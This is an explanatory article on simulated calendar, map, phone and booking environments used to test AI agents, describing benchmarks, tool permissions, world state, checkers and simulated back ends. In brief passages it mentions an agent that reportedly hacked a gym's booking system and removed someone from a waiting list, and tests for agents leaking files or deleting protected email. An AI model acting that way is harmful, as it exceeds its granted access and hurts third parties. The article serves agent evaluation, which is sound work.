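# Simulated tool environments for testing AI agents on scheduling, navigation and booking

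## What a simulated tool environment is and why agents are tested in one

A simulated tool environment is a set of programs that stand in for the services an AI agent would use on someone's behalf, such as a calendar, a map or a booking system. The programs respond much as the real services would, but they hold no real appointments, and a tester can reset them and start again. Researchers use these environments to find out whether an agent can run everyday errands correctly before anyone gives it a real account.

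An agent here is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers wrap it in a program that gives it a request and a list of tools. Tools are functions the agent can call by name with arguments, such as one that adds an event to a calendar. The model writes a call, the program runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next call. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated university campus named StuLife, in which each response may contain exactly one action and a call to a function named "finish" ends the task. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-call-per-step loop for a simulated phone and stops any attempt that reaches 200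 steps. Because the program affects the result, a test of an agent is always a test of the program and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

### One request in six calls

In this example, the agent plays a student who is in building B083 at noon on a Tuesday in the third week of term. It is told to find a room that fits six people and has a screen, for a time this afternoon when the student's advisor is free, then book it, add the booking to the calendar and walk there. The tools below are based on StuLife's, but the request and the replies are invented.

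1. The agent calls `calendar.view_schedule` with the advisor's email address and "Week 3, Tuesday". The reply shows the advisor busy from 13:00 to 14:00 and again from 15:30 onwards.
2. It asks the reservation system which rooms are free that afternoon. Four come back. One seats four people. Another seats eight but has no screen. A third has the seats and the screen but is free only from 16:00. The last, in building B014, has six seats, a screen and a free hour from 14:00.
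3. It books the room in B014 from 14:00 to 15:00 and gets a confirmation.
4. It calls `calendar.add_event` on the student's own calendar, with a title, the room and the time.
5. It calls `map.find_optimal_path` from B083 to B014 and gets a path back.
6. It passes that path to `geography.walk_to`, which moves the student to the new building.

(A careful agent would also look at the student's own schedule before booking, which makes seven.)

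Viewing the schedule, listing the rooms and planning the route are read actions, which look something up without changing anything. Booking, adding the event and walking are write actions because they change the world state, which is everything the simulated world currently holds, including events, bookings, locations, settings and the time. Some environments build this distinction into their tools. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) gives an in-car assistant 29 "get" tools, 27 "set" tools and two that do neither, one of which only lets the agent draft a plan.

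An unnecessary read action only takes a little time, but the effect of a mistaken write action persists. If the agent books the eight-seat room, notices that it has no screen, and then books the right room without cancelling the first, the student gets a suitable room but nobody else can book the eight-seat room for that hour. The stray booking is a side effect, a change to the world state that the task did not call for.

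A task consists of a starting world state, a request and a rule for deciding whether the agent met the request. One attempt at a task is a run, and the full record of its messages, tool calls and results is the transcript. (Papers also use "trial" for a run and "trajectory" or "trace" for a transcript.) The tester keeps the correct outcome, called the answer key, hidden from the agent. A checker, which may be a program or another model, decides whether the run succeeded. What the agent says in the transcript may not match the world state. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

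Many errands also require the agent to talk with someone and follow rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), developed at the company Sierra, simulates customer-service settings in which the agent must follow a written policy while talking to a language model that plays the customer. In one airline example, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The policy forbids changes to a basic-economy ticket but permits cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent therefore has to read the reservation, notice both the fare class and the booking time, explain the situation and offer to cancel and rebook. The customer decides just to cancel, and the agent makes its only write action, the cancellation, after that decision.

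### The formal model in plain words

Cai et al. and Yao et al. both describe their simulated environments as partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of decision-making with incomplete information. The model's parts are easy to match to those of the room example.

The state, s, is everything true of the world at a given moment, including every booking on campus and the advisor's afternoon schedule. An action, a, is a tool call or a message. A transition rule, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier events. After each action the agent receives an observation, o, which reveals part of the state, such as the list of free rooms but not the calendar. A reward, R, scores how well things went. Cai and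 colleagues add a set of goals, because the same campus is used for many tasks, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

Partial observability is the important part for testing. The state includes the advisor's busy hours from the start, but the agent cannot know them without checking the calendar. Read actions are useful because they give the agent this information, even though they change nothing in the world. An agent that books 14:00 without checking may reach the right state by luck, but the same approach will fail on a day when the advisor is busy then.

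The model also shows which parts of an environment are random. StuLife's mechanics are deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same state. Yao and colleagues split the state into a database, which follows fixed code, and a user. The user is random because a language model writes each reply anew, so two runs of the same task can diverge even if the agent starts both the same way.

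### What a test of single calls misses

A simpler way to test tool use is to show a model one request and some function descriptions and check whether it writes the right call. In *ToolSandbox*, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025) compare such tests with the simulated phone they built at Apple. In the version they examined, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of models, averaged 0.78 tool calls per test case, compared with 3.80 in ToolSandbox.

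A single-call test usefully measures whether a model can pick a function and fill in its arguments, but it cannot measure whether the call was a good idea at that moment. In the example, a call to book the room with a screen when it comes free at 16:00 would be well formed. The booking would be wrong only because of an entry in the advisor's calendar, and a test without a world state has no such entry.

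Lu and colleagues built many of their scenarios around this gap. In one, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off, and the message tool returns a connection error. The agent has to work out that another tool turns the service on, call that tool, and resend the message. In a harder version, the phone is also in low battery mode, and turning on cellular service fails until the agent turns that mode off. The user mentions none of this. The agent can discover the dependency only by acting and reading the error, so the test needs an environment where the setting exists and the agent's changes to it persist.

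Because state persists between calls, an early mistake can also affect later steps. If the agent misreads the advisor's schedule in its first call, it may make every later call for the booking, the calendar entry and the walk correctly, but the advisor still won't be there when the student arrives.

In a halfway design, the tester gives the model a recorded conversation and asks it to continue. Kirmayr and colleagues object that this conditions the agent on an idealised history. The agent never has to notice and repair its own errors, which is a large part of doing errands.

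### Why testers do not use real calendars and booking desks

All of this could be done with a spare account on a real calendar and a real booking site. The most serious problem is that many actions there can't be undone. For example, an email can't be unsent, and someone else may take a cancelled slot within seconds.

Testing multiplies the problem, because one evaluation involves thousands of attempts. For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built mock versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, and put agents through 7,224 runs in them. More than half of the 44 tasks test for harmful behaviour, such as leaking confidential files or deleting protected email, which nobody could responsibly test on a live account. Training by trial and error is riskier still, because the agent is meant to try things. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to that kind of training,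 warns that a live delete button can mean "an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." It rules out irreversible actions until agents reach production, where a person must approve the risky ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same case about production databases and financial services.

An agent can harm people other than those running it. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) relays a report that the agent also removed someone from the gym's waiting list. A simulated gym would have recorded the same act without harming anyone.

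Privacy is a separate difficulty, because a useful test calendar needs plausible appointments and the most plausible ones belong to real people. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, took the requests for their travel test, TravelBench, from four months of logs at Amap, Alibaba's map service. They used a language model to remove details such as company addresses and number plates, and people then checked all 500 of the user preferences for the conversational tasks by hand. Froger and colleagues instead generated their phone owners, with contacts that match across messaging and email and events that fit the owner's availability.

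Live services also change between runs. If two agents take the room test one after the other on a real campus system and the first succeeds, the room is gone when the second begins, so their scores no longer measure the same thing. Even without this competition, services go offline, limit the number of requests or change the format of their replies. *DynSTEER* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents while they are still working, gives these three problems as its reasons for using only the 509 ToolSandbox scenarios that run entirely on local software. A simulated environment can start every run from the same state. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a privacy test with mock email and calendar services, resets the services and loads the task's own records before each run, and clears them afterwards.

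Finally, an outside tester can see only what a live service's screens and functions show, not its true state. Li and colleagues copy each mock service's database before the agent starts and compare the copy with the database at the end. This can expose the forgotten second booking or a deleted appointment that the agent never mentioned.

Simulated environments are less realistic than live services. Li and colleagues complain that earlier mock services left out features that make real ones awkward, such as email threads and file permissions that pass from folder to folder. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) concedes that a sandbox may omit things that happen in deployment, but argues that a fair comparison between models needs matched conditions, and that controlled and live tests provide different evidence. That seems right, and it suggests testing agents in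 the simulated world first, then running a closely supervised trial on real services.

### The main environments

The environments below differ in setting and in what an agent must do. The counts come from the environments' makers, and the years are when the papers were published.

| Environment | Maker | Year | Setting | Tools | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Apple | 2025 | A phone with messages, contacts, reminders and settings | 34 | 1,032 |
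| τ-bench | Sierra | 2025 | Customer service for a shop and an airline | 28 (15 shop, 13 airline) | 165 (115 shop, 50 airline) |
| StuLife | East China Normal University and partners | 2025 | A university campus over one term | Email, calendar, map, walking, booking, reference and course-registration tools | 1,284 |
| TravelBench | Alibaba's Amap, Renmin University of China and partners | 2025 | Travel questions and trip planning in China | 10 | 1,100 |
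| Gaia2 | Meta | 2026 | A phone with 12 apps whose clock keeps running | 101 | 1,120 |
| CAR-bench | BMW and Augsburg University | 2026 | A voice assistant in a car | 58 | 240 |

The totals are a poor guide to how much each environment tests. Lu and colleagues count 24 tools in τ-bench, but its two lists add up to 28, possibly because some tools serve both the shop and the airline. Of Gaia2's 1,120 scenarios, 800 are distinct and 320 are variants that add faults and distractions or replace the apps with other agents. StuLife's tasks follow one another through a single simulated term, so a course that the agent registers for in the first week stays on its timetable in every later task. The TravelBench tools that Cheng and colleagues name search for places, trains and flights, check the weather and plan routes, so an agent using them can recommend a bad train but can't cancel a ticket by mistake.

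## Designing the tools and the world behind them

An agent can make only the mistakes that its tools permit, so designers have to decide what each tool changes, which requests it rejects and what information it returns. They then have to supply the data the agent will act on. StuLife's campus is a good example of these decisions because Cai and colleagues describe its systems one by one, and most of them have an everyday counterpart.

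### The campus tools

The calendar functions take an argument called `calendar_id`, which is "self" for the student's own calendar and an official email address for any other. The agent's permissions depend on whose calendar it names. On the student's own calendar, it can create, read, change and delete events. It can add events to a student club's calendar but can't change or delete them afterwards. On an advisor's calendar, it can see only which hours are busy or free.

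These permissions affect how much an error matters. The agent can correct a wrong entry in its own calendar, but not one it has made in the club's calendar. It can't add a meeting to an advisor's calendar, so it has to find a free hour and send an email. This exchange is only partly realistic because StuLife's email system just logs what the agent sends, so the advisor never replies to say that the hour is no longer free.

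The agent gets around campus using two systems, a map and a geography system. The map is a read-only record of the buildings, the rooms and their properties. The agent can use it to look up a building's ID by name or nickname, find a room, list every building with a coffee shop, or compute the best path between two places. The geography system tracks the student's current location. Its `walk_to` function accepts only the complete path that the map returned, not the name of a destination, so the agent has to plan before it can move. This lets a tester distinguish a planning error, such as a route from the wrong starting building, from a failure to walk a correctly planned route.

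A path request can include constraints, such as that the route should be covered and not too crowded. Cai and colleagues treat these as penalties that add to a path's total weight, and they use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, to find the route with the lowest total. The same algorithm produces the answer key, so an agent that supplies the right arguments gets the right route. Penalties make sense for rain or crowds but less sense for accessibility, another of the constraints, because a wheelchair user can't accept a flight of steps in exchange for a shorter walk.

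StuLife's reservation system covers places such as library study rooms and seminar halls. Much of the difficulty is working out what to book. A request may mention plugging in a laptop instead of asking for a seat with a power outlet. Some requests also don't name the library. StuLife keeps all the books on a given topic in a single library, so the agent has to look up the topic in the catalogue to find the right library before looking for a seat there.

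The campus has two collections of reference material, organised differently. Textbooks and the student handbook have four levels: book, chapter, section and article. An agent looking for the article "Breadth-First Search" opens the textbook *A Panorama of Computing*, finds the chapter "Search" and the section "Uninformed Search", and then lists the articles in it. Clubs and advisors are in a flat directory, where the agent can list a whole category, such as every sports club, or fetch one full profile by name or ID. Cai and colleagues want to see whether the agent adapts its search to the structure. However, the function that opens an article accepts an exact title, so an agent that guesses the title could apparently skip the levels above it.

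In course registration, the agent adds courses to a draft that it can edit freely before submitting the whole draft in one action. Each course has a popularity score, and the agent assigns a limited supply of priority passes to the courses it wants. A B-Pass guarantees a place in a course with a score below 85, an A-Pass in one with a score below 95, and an S-Pass in any course. The transcript shows whether the agent noticed a wrongly assigned pass before submitting the draft or only after the system rejected it.

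### Lasting state, fixed rules and a separate task controller

Cai and colleagues built the campus on three principles. The first is that the world's state persists. According to their project page, the whole campus is a single Python object that lasts through the evaluation. Even the student's location carries over until the next simulated day, when it resets to a default place such as the dormitory.

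Lasting state lets a tester observe delayed consequences, such as a careless booking that causes trouble two weeks later. It also gives the agent somewhere to keep notes. In StuLife's main protocol, the agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, so it can recover only what it saved with a tool such as the calendar.

This makes the campus more realistic but makes scores harder to compare. By the tenth week, the campus may be in quite a different state for each agent, and one agent may fail a task because of something it did in the second week. Cai and colleagues partly fix this in the course-selection tasks, where the last stage, a story about joining an "Excellent Student Program", leads every agent that has performed correctly to the same final timetable. Gaia2 runs on Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform described in *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025).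 Its scenarios run independently, so an early mistake can't affect a later scenario, but agents also aren't tested on handling the consequences of mistakes from earlier scenarios.

StuLife's second principle is that its rules contain no randomness, so a tester can reproduce an agent's failure by replaying its calls. The reservation system is an exception, since it randomly fills in availability for places that don't concern the current task. The drawback of this principle is that nothing on the campus breaks by accident. Real booking sites time out, and sometimes the right response is to try again. StuLife therefore doesn't test whether an agent can tell a temporary fault from a permanent refusal. Cai and colleagues plan to add chance outcomes, and rules that change while the simulation runs, in later versions.

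A designer can make random faults repeatable by giving the environment a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Andrews and colleagues do this, so the same starting state and seed produce the same behaviour. In Gaia2's noise scenarios, a tool fails with a default probability of 0.1, and ten irrelevant events, such as new emails or new products in a shop, arrive per minute. Some tools also have altered descriptions or arguments. If calls fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, even in an errand of only six calls like the room booking in the previous section.

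Seeding the faults doesn't make the comparison between agents perfectly fair, because agents that make different calls may meet the faults at different points. It seems best to run the tasks without faults first, then repeat them with seeded faults. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much the faults affect performance.

The third principle is to keep the environment separate from the tasks. The environment carries out actions such as booking a room or moving a student. A separate program, the task controller, presents the request, passes the agent's calls to the environment and compares the final state with the answer key. Designers can therefore add a task without rewriting the campus, and `walk_to` works the same way whether the student is going to an exam or exploring.

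The drawback is that the campus doesn't respond to what the student is trying to do. A librarian who heard the student's plan might point out that the books are in another building, but StuLife's directory only returns results for the query it receives. The separation is also incomplete, because the reservation system uses the current task's answer to generate the free slots. Whenever the world uses the answer key, the tester has to make sure the agent can't infer the answer from how the options look.

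Designers must also restrict the agent's access to the simulated world. In ToolSandbox, the agent can read and change the stored world state only through tools. Andrews and colleagues label every tool to show whether the agent, the user or the environment may call it. In their sample messaging app, the agent and the user can both send messages, but only the environment can deliver an incoming one. Without that restriction, an agent waiting for a friend's reply could write the reply itself.

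### Dependencies that the request does not mention

The dependency in StuLife's two-step walk is explicit, since the agent can read in the description of `walk_to` that the tool needs a path. The dependencies in ToolSandbox are less obvious because they involve the phone's settings. Messages need cellular service, searches that use web services need wifi, and anything that uses the phone's position needs location service. The agent can't turn on any of the three while low-battery mode is active. Lu and colleagues count 44% of their tools as inspecting, changing or depending on the world state.

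In the harder version of the text-message task from the previous section, both cellular service and low-battery mode stand in the way. A good run could go like this:

1. The agent calls `search_contacts` and gets the friend's phone number.
2. It calls `send_message` with the number and the text. The call fails with a `ConnectionError`, because cellular service is off.
3. It calls `set_cellular_service` to turn the service on. This fails too, with a `PermissionError`, because low-battery mode is on.
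4. It turns low-battery mode off, which succeeds.
5. It calls `set_cellular_service` again, and this time the service comes on.
6. It calls `send_message` again, and the message goes out.

The agent has to keep track of two unfinished jobs and return to them in reverse order. After step 4, it may go back to the message too early, while cellular service is still off. Lu and colleagues show GPT-4 making a similar mistake in a task that needed the phone's location. While dealing with low-battery mode, it lost track of the fact that location service was still off, so its request for the current location failed. An agent that makes such mistakes can still finish the task, but it wastes steps on predictable errors.

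The wording of the errors largely determines what this tests. The agent would have to guess if every failure returned only "failed", but could copy the fix if the error named the exact call needed. ToolSandbox is between these extremes, since the documentation for `send_message` lists the `ConnectionError` and its cause, but the agent has to work out which tool will fix it. A cautious agent can also avoid the error by first checking with another tool whether cellular service is on.

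Some models can issue several calls at once, which is useful for checking the weather in two cities but a bad idea when one call depends on another. If an agent turns on cellular service and sends a message in the same batch, the outcome on a real phone might depend on which call finishes first. Lu and colleagues remove this element of chance by having their system produce the bad outcome whenever it detects such a conflict. This is harsher than real life, where the calls would sometimes succeed, but a tester would want to know about the agent's mistake even then.

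### Formats, crowded toolboxes and vague names

People say "this Friday", but a calendar function may need a date in a fixed format. Lu and colleagues use "canonicalization" to mean converting such a phrase into its canonical form, the standard version that the tool accepts. An agent can do some conversions from general knowledge, such as turning "$" into the currency code USD or "1B" into 1,000,000,000. Others require more information. The agent needs to know today's date to convert "this Friday" to 5/24/2024, and it may need to look up "Golden Gate Bridge" to get the coordinates 37.8199, −122.4786.

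ToolSandbox includes small utility tools that get the current time, convert it into a date and weekday, and look up coordinates. The agent can skip these tools. Larger models tend to recall the coordinates of famous places from memory, which is usually safe because those coordinates don't change. Skipping the date tools is riskier. In one transcript, GPT-4 handled "next Friday 5PM" by adding 6 days and 16 hours to the current time, without checking what day it was. Dates also matter in a large share of the scenarios. Among the tools whose use the answer keys check directly, the one that gets the current time appears most often, at 296 times, followed by contact search at 168.

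StuLife is similarly strict. An event time must look like "Week 3, Monday, 15:00-16:00", and the path planner requires a building ID such as B083. A calendar tool could instead accept "this Friday" and work out the date itself, as some real ones do, but then the test would no longer measure whether the agent can work out dates. That design may still be right if the agent will eventually use such a calendar.

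Designers also decide how many tools do the same job. Lu and colleagues gave each subject area at least one search tool that accepts every search field and returns all the relevant information. Questions about humidity and the lowest temperature both go through `search_weather`, and the agent picks out the value it needs. Using one tool for both means the people writing the answer keys have fewer correct routes to anticipate. But the agent gets less practice at choosing between overlapping services than it would need on an ordinary phone.

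Lu and colleagues restore some of that difficulty by adding distractor tools, which the task doesn't require. They run versions of a scenario with no distractors, 3, 10 and every remaining tool in the sandbox. They favour distractors that are from the same subject area as the necessary tools or have similar text. An agent that needs `modify_reminder` may therefore also find `add_reminder`, and choosing the wrong one would leave the user with two reminders.

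Four further versions make the documentation worse, each with three distractors present:

- The tool's name becomes vague, so that `send_message` turns into something like `messages_0`.
- The one-line summary of what the tool does disappears.
- The explanations of the arguments disappear.
- The argument types disappear, so the agent no longer sees whether a value should be text or a number.

Each version leaves enough information to solve the task. An agent given a vague tool name can still read the summary, and if the types are missing, a wrong guess produces an error that gives the expected type. The effects varied by model, and none of the four versions lowered every model's score. A ranking of models obtained with clear tool names may therefore not hold with poor ones, which is a reason to test with documentation as untidy as the agent will meet in use.

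Removing tools changes the task more drastically. If the user wants a reminder for tomorrow and the agent cannot find out today's date, it should say so. Lu and colleagues use this design to check whether an agent admits that it lacks something or makes up a value.

StuLife also limits which tools the agent can use in each task, partly to focus each test on particular abilities. For example, Cai and colleagues say that the course-selection tools are available only in the planning and registration phases. But their table also lists those tools for the campus-exploration tasks, where they have no obvious use. If the table is right, the tools are unintended distractors for an agent trying to find the library.

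### Making invented data agree

Many errands involve several apps. If someone asks an agent to move a lunch with Ana and let her know, the agent needs her contact details, the calendar event and a way to email or message her. If Ana's email address in the contact list differs from the one on her emails, an agent could reasonably use either. The answer key probably contains only one, so a competent agent could fail because of an error in the data.

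If a language model generates a simulated phone's contacts, emails and events in separate batches, each batch may look plausible but contradict the others. Andrews and colleagues deal with this by controlling the order of generation. They start from a persona, a short description of an invented person, and infer a plausible country and location. They then generate the rest using a dependency graph, which records which apps rely on content from other apps. For instance, the generator can write the contacts first and use them when writing the emails, so that the senders are people the phone's owner knows. The model writes free text first, and a further step turns it into the fields that each app requires.

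Andrews and colleagues call each finished phone a universe. One belongs to a retired French physics professor and another to a Chinese professional athlete. A universe holds an average of about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text, or about 800,000 once the content is in structured form, not counting the phone's files. Froger and colleagues use ten universes in Gaia2. The method captures the main links between apps, such as the matching contacts mentioned in the previous section, but Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't handle more complex dependencies. For example, a receipt in the inbox might need to match a ride in the taxi app and a gap in the calendar. People are unlikely to read 400,000 tokens to find such mismatches, so it is worth writing small programs to check for the most important ones, such as a person who is invited to an event but has no contact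 entry.

Cai and colleagues rely more on settling the facts of a task before writing the request. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to invent the campus background, including the road network, library seating, course catalogue, faculty profiles and handbook. Ordinary programs then used this background to work out the facts of each everyday task, such as which buildings a walk should pass. Finally, the model turned those facts into a request in natural language.

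The model could still introduce contradictions while writing, so its instructions include many restrictions. For course selection, it has to justify every course that the student should add or drop and every change of pass. In library tasks, the student is a computer science major, so reading about artificial intelligence, mathematics, psychology or military theory may be for coursework, but reading about anything else must be out of personal interest. Cai and colleagues also inspected a sample of the finished data by hand.

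Data should agree at the start of a run, but they needn't always agree afterwards. Once the agent moves Ana's lunch, her old email should still mention the original time, as it would in real life, because noticing that Ana has the old time and telling her the new one is part of the errand. But when the same current fact appears in two places, the environment should make them agree. For example, if a booking desk shows a room as free, its confirmation page shouldn't show that someone else has it.

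### Which rules the tools should enforce

A world also has rules about what the agent may do. For each rule, the designer can either have the tool enforce it, so that a forbidden call fails, or let the tool carry out the call and make the agent responsible for not making it. The table gives examples from StuLife and ToolSandbox.

| Rule | Who applies it | What happens if the agent ignores it | What the test measures |
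|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write in an advisor's calendar (StuLife) | The tool | The system doesn't allow the change | Whether the agent finds a permitted way to arrange the meeting |
| Use a strong enough pass for a popular course (StuLife) | The tool | The agent doesn't get the place | Planning with limited resources |
| Turn on cellular service before sending a message (ToolSandbox) | The tool | The call fails with an error | Diagnosis and recovery |
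| Don't schedule two things at once (StuLife) | The agent | Both events go into the calendar | Whether the agent checks before adding |
| Use the library seat you booked (StuLife) | The agent | The overall score drops later | Follow-through |
| Ask before an action that matters (ToolSandbox) | The agent | The action goes ahead | Judgement about when to ask |

The entry on double bookings is an inference from Cai and colleagues' list of planned additions, which includes a calendar that detects conflicts. They state explicitly that the agent loses points if it books a library seat without using it. It also loses points if it misses a meeting that it scheduled itself. Both deductions come out of the six points for personal responsibility in StuLife's overall score of 100. The general instructions tell the agent to be in the right place at the right time, but they don't mention this deduction.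 A student would probably know not to hold an empty seat, but whether an agent should know this without a written rule is debatable. A low score here could mean either that the agent forgot its booking or that it saw nothing wrong with leaving the seat empty.

Lu and colleagues discuss the last row as a limitation of ToolSandbox, which has no compulsory confirmation step. They note that most systems of this kind let the model decide when to ask for confirmation, and suggest that the program around the model could enforce it instead. That would probably make a product safer, but in a test it would hide whether the model itself can tell a harmless action from one that needs the user's approval.

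A simulated tool that enforces too many rules can make a careless agent look good. If every wrong call fails harmlessly, the agent can succeed by trying things until something works. The same habit does damage in a real calendar that accepts every event. But if the tool enforces no rules, the checker has to look for each violation, and the tester has to be sure that the agent could have known the rule.

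The best default is to copy the service that the agent will use. A simulated calendar should accept overlapping events, and a simulated booking desk should refuse to book a room that is already taken, if the real services do. When a rule matters a great deal, the tester can run the same tasks with and without the tool enforcing it. An agent that succeeds only when the tool blocks its mistakes needs a real service that blocks them too.

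## Choosing what answers the tool calls: code, recordings, a language model or real software

An agent sees only a tool's description and the replies it gets back, so a designer can choose what produces those replies, which programmers call the back end. StuLife, ToolSandbox and τ-bench use purpose-built code. A designer can instead return replies recorded from a real service, have a language model make up each reply, or let the agent use a real application filled with invented data.

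Four considerations affect the choice. Fidelity is how closely the back end's replies and state changes match those of the real service. Repeatability is whether the same calls from the same starting state give the same results. Coverage is how well the back end handles calls that nobody anticipated. Cost includes both building the back end and running it.

| Back end | Fidelity | Repeatability | Unexpected calls | Cost |
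|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code over a database | Limited by what the designer knows about the service | High | An error, if the designer left the function out | Programming for every service, then very cheap runs |
| Recordings | High for lookups, poor for bookings | High for anything recorded | Depends on whether the tester stored replies or the data behind them | Collecting the data, then cheap runs |
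| A language model | Varies by model, and is worst when a call changes several things | Low, unless the tester saves the replies | Almost always a plausible reply, which may be false | Little to build, but every tool call needs a model call |
| Real software | Highest | Depends on rebuilding the same starting state | The same as in real use | Slow to prepare and slow to run |

### Code over a database

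Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment*, a small example of the coded approach, is a calendar server that testers can run on their own machines. It uses OpenEnv, a shared interface for agent environments. The interface has three operations: `reset` starts a new run, `step` carries out one action, and `state` reports on the run in progress.

The tester describes each scenario in a configuration file, which contains the request, the agent's general instructions, the login details for the calendar and the SQL queries that check the outcome. The configuration file also names an SQL file that fills the calendar with appointments.

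For the room-booking request in the first section, the SQL file would include the advisor's two busy periods. One query could check that the student has exactly one event in B014 from 14:00 to 15:00 that Tuesday. Another could count the original appointments, in case the agent deleted any. If the tester changes one line so that the advisor's second busy period starts at 14:00, no room works, and the agent should report that.

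Code backed by a database also keeps its answers consistent with little effort. The function that books a room adds a row to a table, and the function that lists free rooms reads the same table, so a booked room drops off the list.

The main weakness of code is that it does only what its author thinks the real service does. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for Lark, a workplace suite with chat and calendars. They set up test accounts and recorded the real server's replies to valid calls and to deliberately faulty ones, such as calls missing a required field. A language model then used the recordings to write Python copies of the tools.

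The copies and the live server received the same 50 calls, half of which had succeeded on the server. Each copy started with the data the server had held before the call. The copies accepted or rejected the call as the server had in 47 cases (94%). Copies written from the documentation alone matched the server in only 29 cases (58%), when guessing would have matched about 25. They rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, so an agent tested on them would have lost marks for making valid calls.

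Even a 94% match rate could cause trouble over a whole errand. If mismatches were as common in ordinary use as in this sample, about 31% of six-call errands would contain at least one, by the earlier calculation for random faults. Still, the comparison is a strong reason to record how the real service behaves, especially when it refuses a call, before writing a copy of it.

### Recorded replies and recorded data

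For TravelBench, Cheng and colleagues had several models work on the tasks repeatedly with live travel tools, and saved every call with its reply. The cache holds about 200,000 calls. When an agent under test makes a call that is in the cache, it gets the saved reply, which came from a live tool and is the same every time.

Agents also make calls that aren't in the cache, sometimes only because they write "Beijing City" where an earlier model wrote "Beijing". For these calls, an embedding model converts the arguments into a list of numbers, which a search program uses to find the eight cached calls with the most similar arguments. A language model then reads those calls and their replies and writes a new reply in the same style. A separate check records calls with missing or out-of-range arguments as agent errors.

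This should work well for "Beijing City", because the closest saved call requests the same information. It is riskier when an agent looks up a restaurant that no earlier model did, because the eight examples are then about other restaurants and the language model has to invent the details. Agents that search in unusual ways will get more invented replies than agents that behave like the models that filled the cache, which could bias a comparison. It would help to report each agent's share of uncached calls, and to save every invented reply so that the next agent to make the same call gets the same one.

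*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by storing the data instead of the replies. Its travel-planning test uses a fixed snapshot of 40 Chinese cities, with 7.2 million records of journeys within cities, 309,000 rows of train data and 38,000 rows of flight data. Eleven tools search the snapshot, so a call doesn't have to match an earlier one. The checker uses the same snapshot, so it can't mark a plan wrong because a hotel has since raised its price. The snapshot doesn't cover other cities, but a tool can report that it found nothing instead of guessing.

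Recordings suit lookups much better than bookings, because the right reply to a booking depends on what the agent has already done. A saved confirmation for a library seat is correct the first time but wrong if the agent tries to book the same seat again. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) makes a similar point about customer support, where a reply may depend on the customer's records, the company's policies and earlier parts of the conversation. The paper's test needed 281 tools from a company's production catalogue. The live tools often had no separate copy for testing, so a language model wrote the replies.

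### A language model playing the environment

Language models have been used to answer tool calls since at least 2023. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to simulate more than 400 tools and so produce examples of tool use for training small models. ChatGPT was given only a formal description of each tool and the call to answer. A human reviewer judged 92% of the tool replies in a sample of 100 examples to be effective. But the examples averaged only 1.66 steps, so the simulator rarely had to keep track of anything between calls.

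Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, use the method for longer professional tasks, which average about 16 tool calls, and give a formal definition:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = f_θ(sₜ, aₜ; c)

Here f_θ is the language model that plays the environment. It takes the current state sₜ and the agent's tool call aₜ, and produces the next state sₜ₊₁ and the reply oₜ₊₁. The configuration, c, stays the same throughout the run and has four parts:

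- The system prompt gives the rules of the world, including how to handle errors and how to format replies.
- The tool schema lists the tools with their arguments and example outputs.
- The initial state is structured data, such as a list of rooms and their bookings.
- The state description explains what each field means and how it should change, for instance that the number of remaining rooms falls after each booking.

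A designer can create a new world by writing these four parts, without programming. Hu and colleagues cover 100 job scenarios this way, from emergency triage to train dispatch, many of which have no public software to test on.

Each time the model replies, it must work out the current state sₜ from the initial state and the record of earlier calls, because no file or database stores sₜ.

Suppose the agent in the room task books B014 for 14:00, then lists the free rooms again to check the booking. The simulator should now leave B014 off the list. If it repeats the original list instead, a careful agent may conclude that the booking failed and book the room again. The checker then finds two bookings, and the agent loses marks because it checked its work.

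Hu and colleagues found that scores depend heavily on which model simulates the environment. They ran the same eight agents with three simulators. The agents completed an average of 67.9% of the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents. They had used Gemini 3 Flash to build the tasks and confirm that each one was solvable, which may explain part of the drop.

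They blame the rest on the simulator breaking the rules of the world, and give three examples:

- GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms to an emergency department, and the agent moved a patient into one of them instead of the room it had just vacated.
- It left a database specialist off a staff list, and the agent gave an urgent job to a manager.
- It refused a product return because the 30-day return window had expired, although the task's specification had no such rule.

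Hu and colleagues say that the agent's strategy was correct in each case, but the printed transcripts are less clear. In the hospital task, the request did specify the vacated room. In the staffing task, the agent had searched for tier 3 and above, while the specialist was tier 2. In the last task, the order record listed a 30-day window and a delivery date in 2023, so refusing the return was a reasonable reading of it. These look partly like specification failures, and a designer could prevent the last one by putting the current date and the return rule in the configuration.

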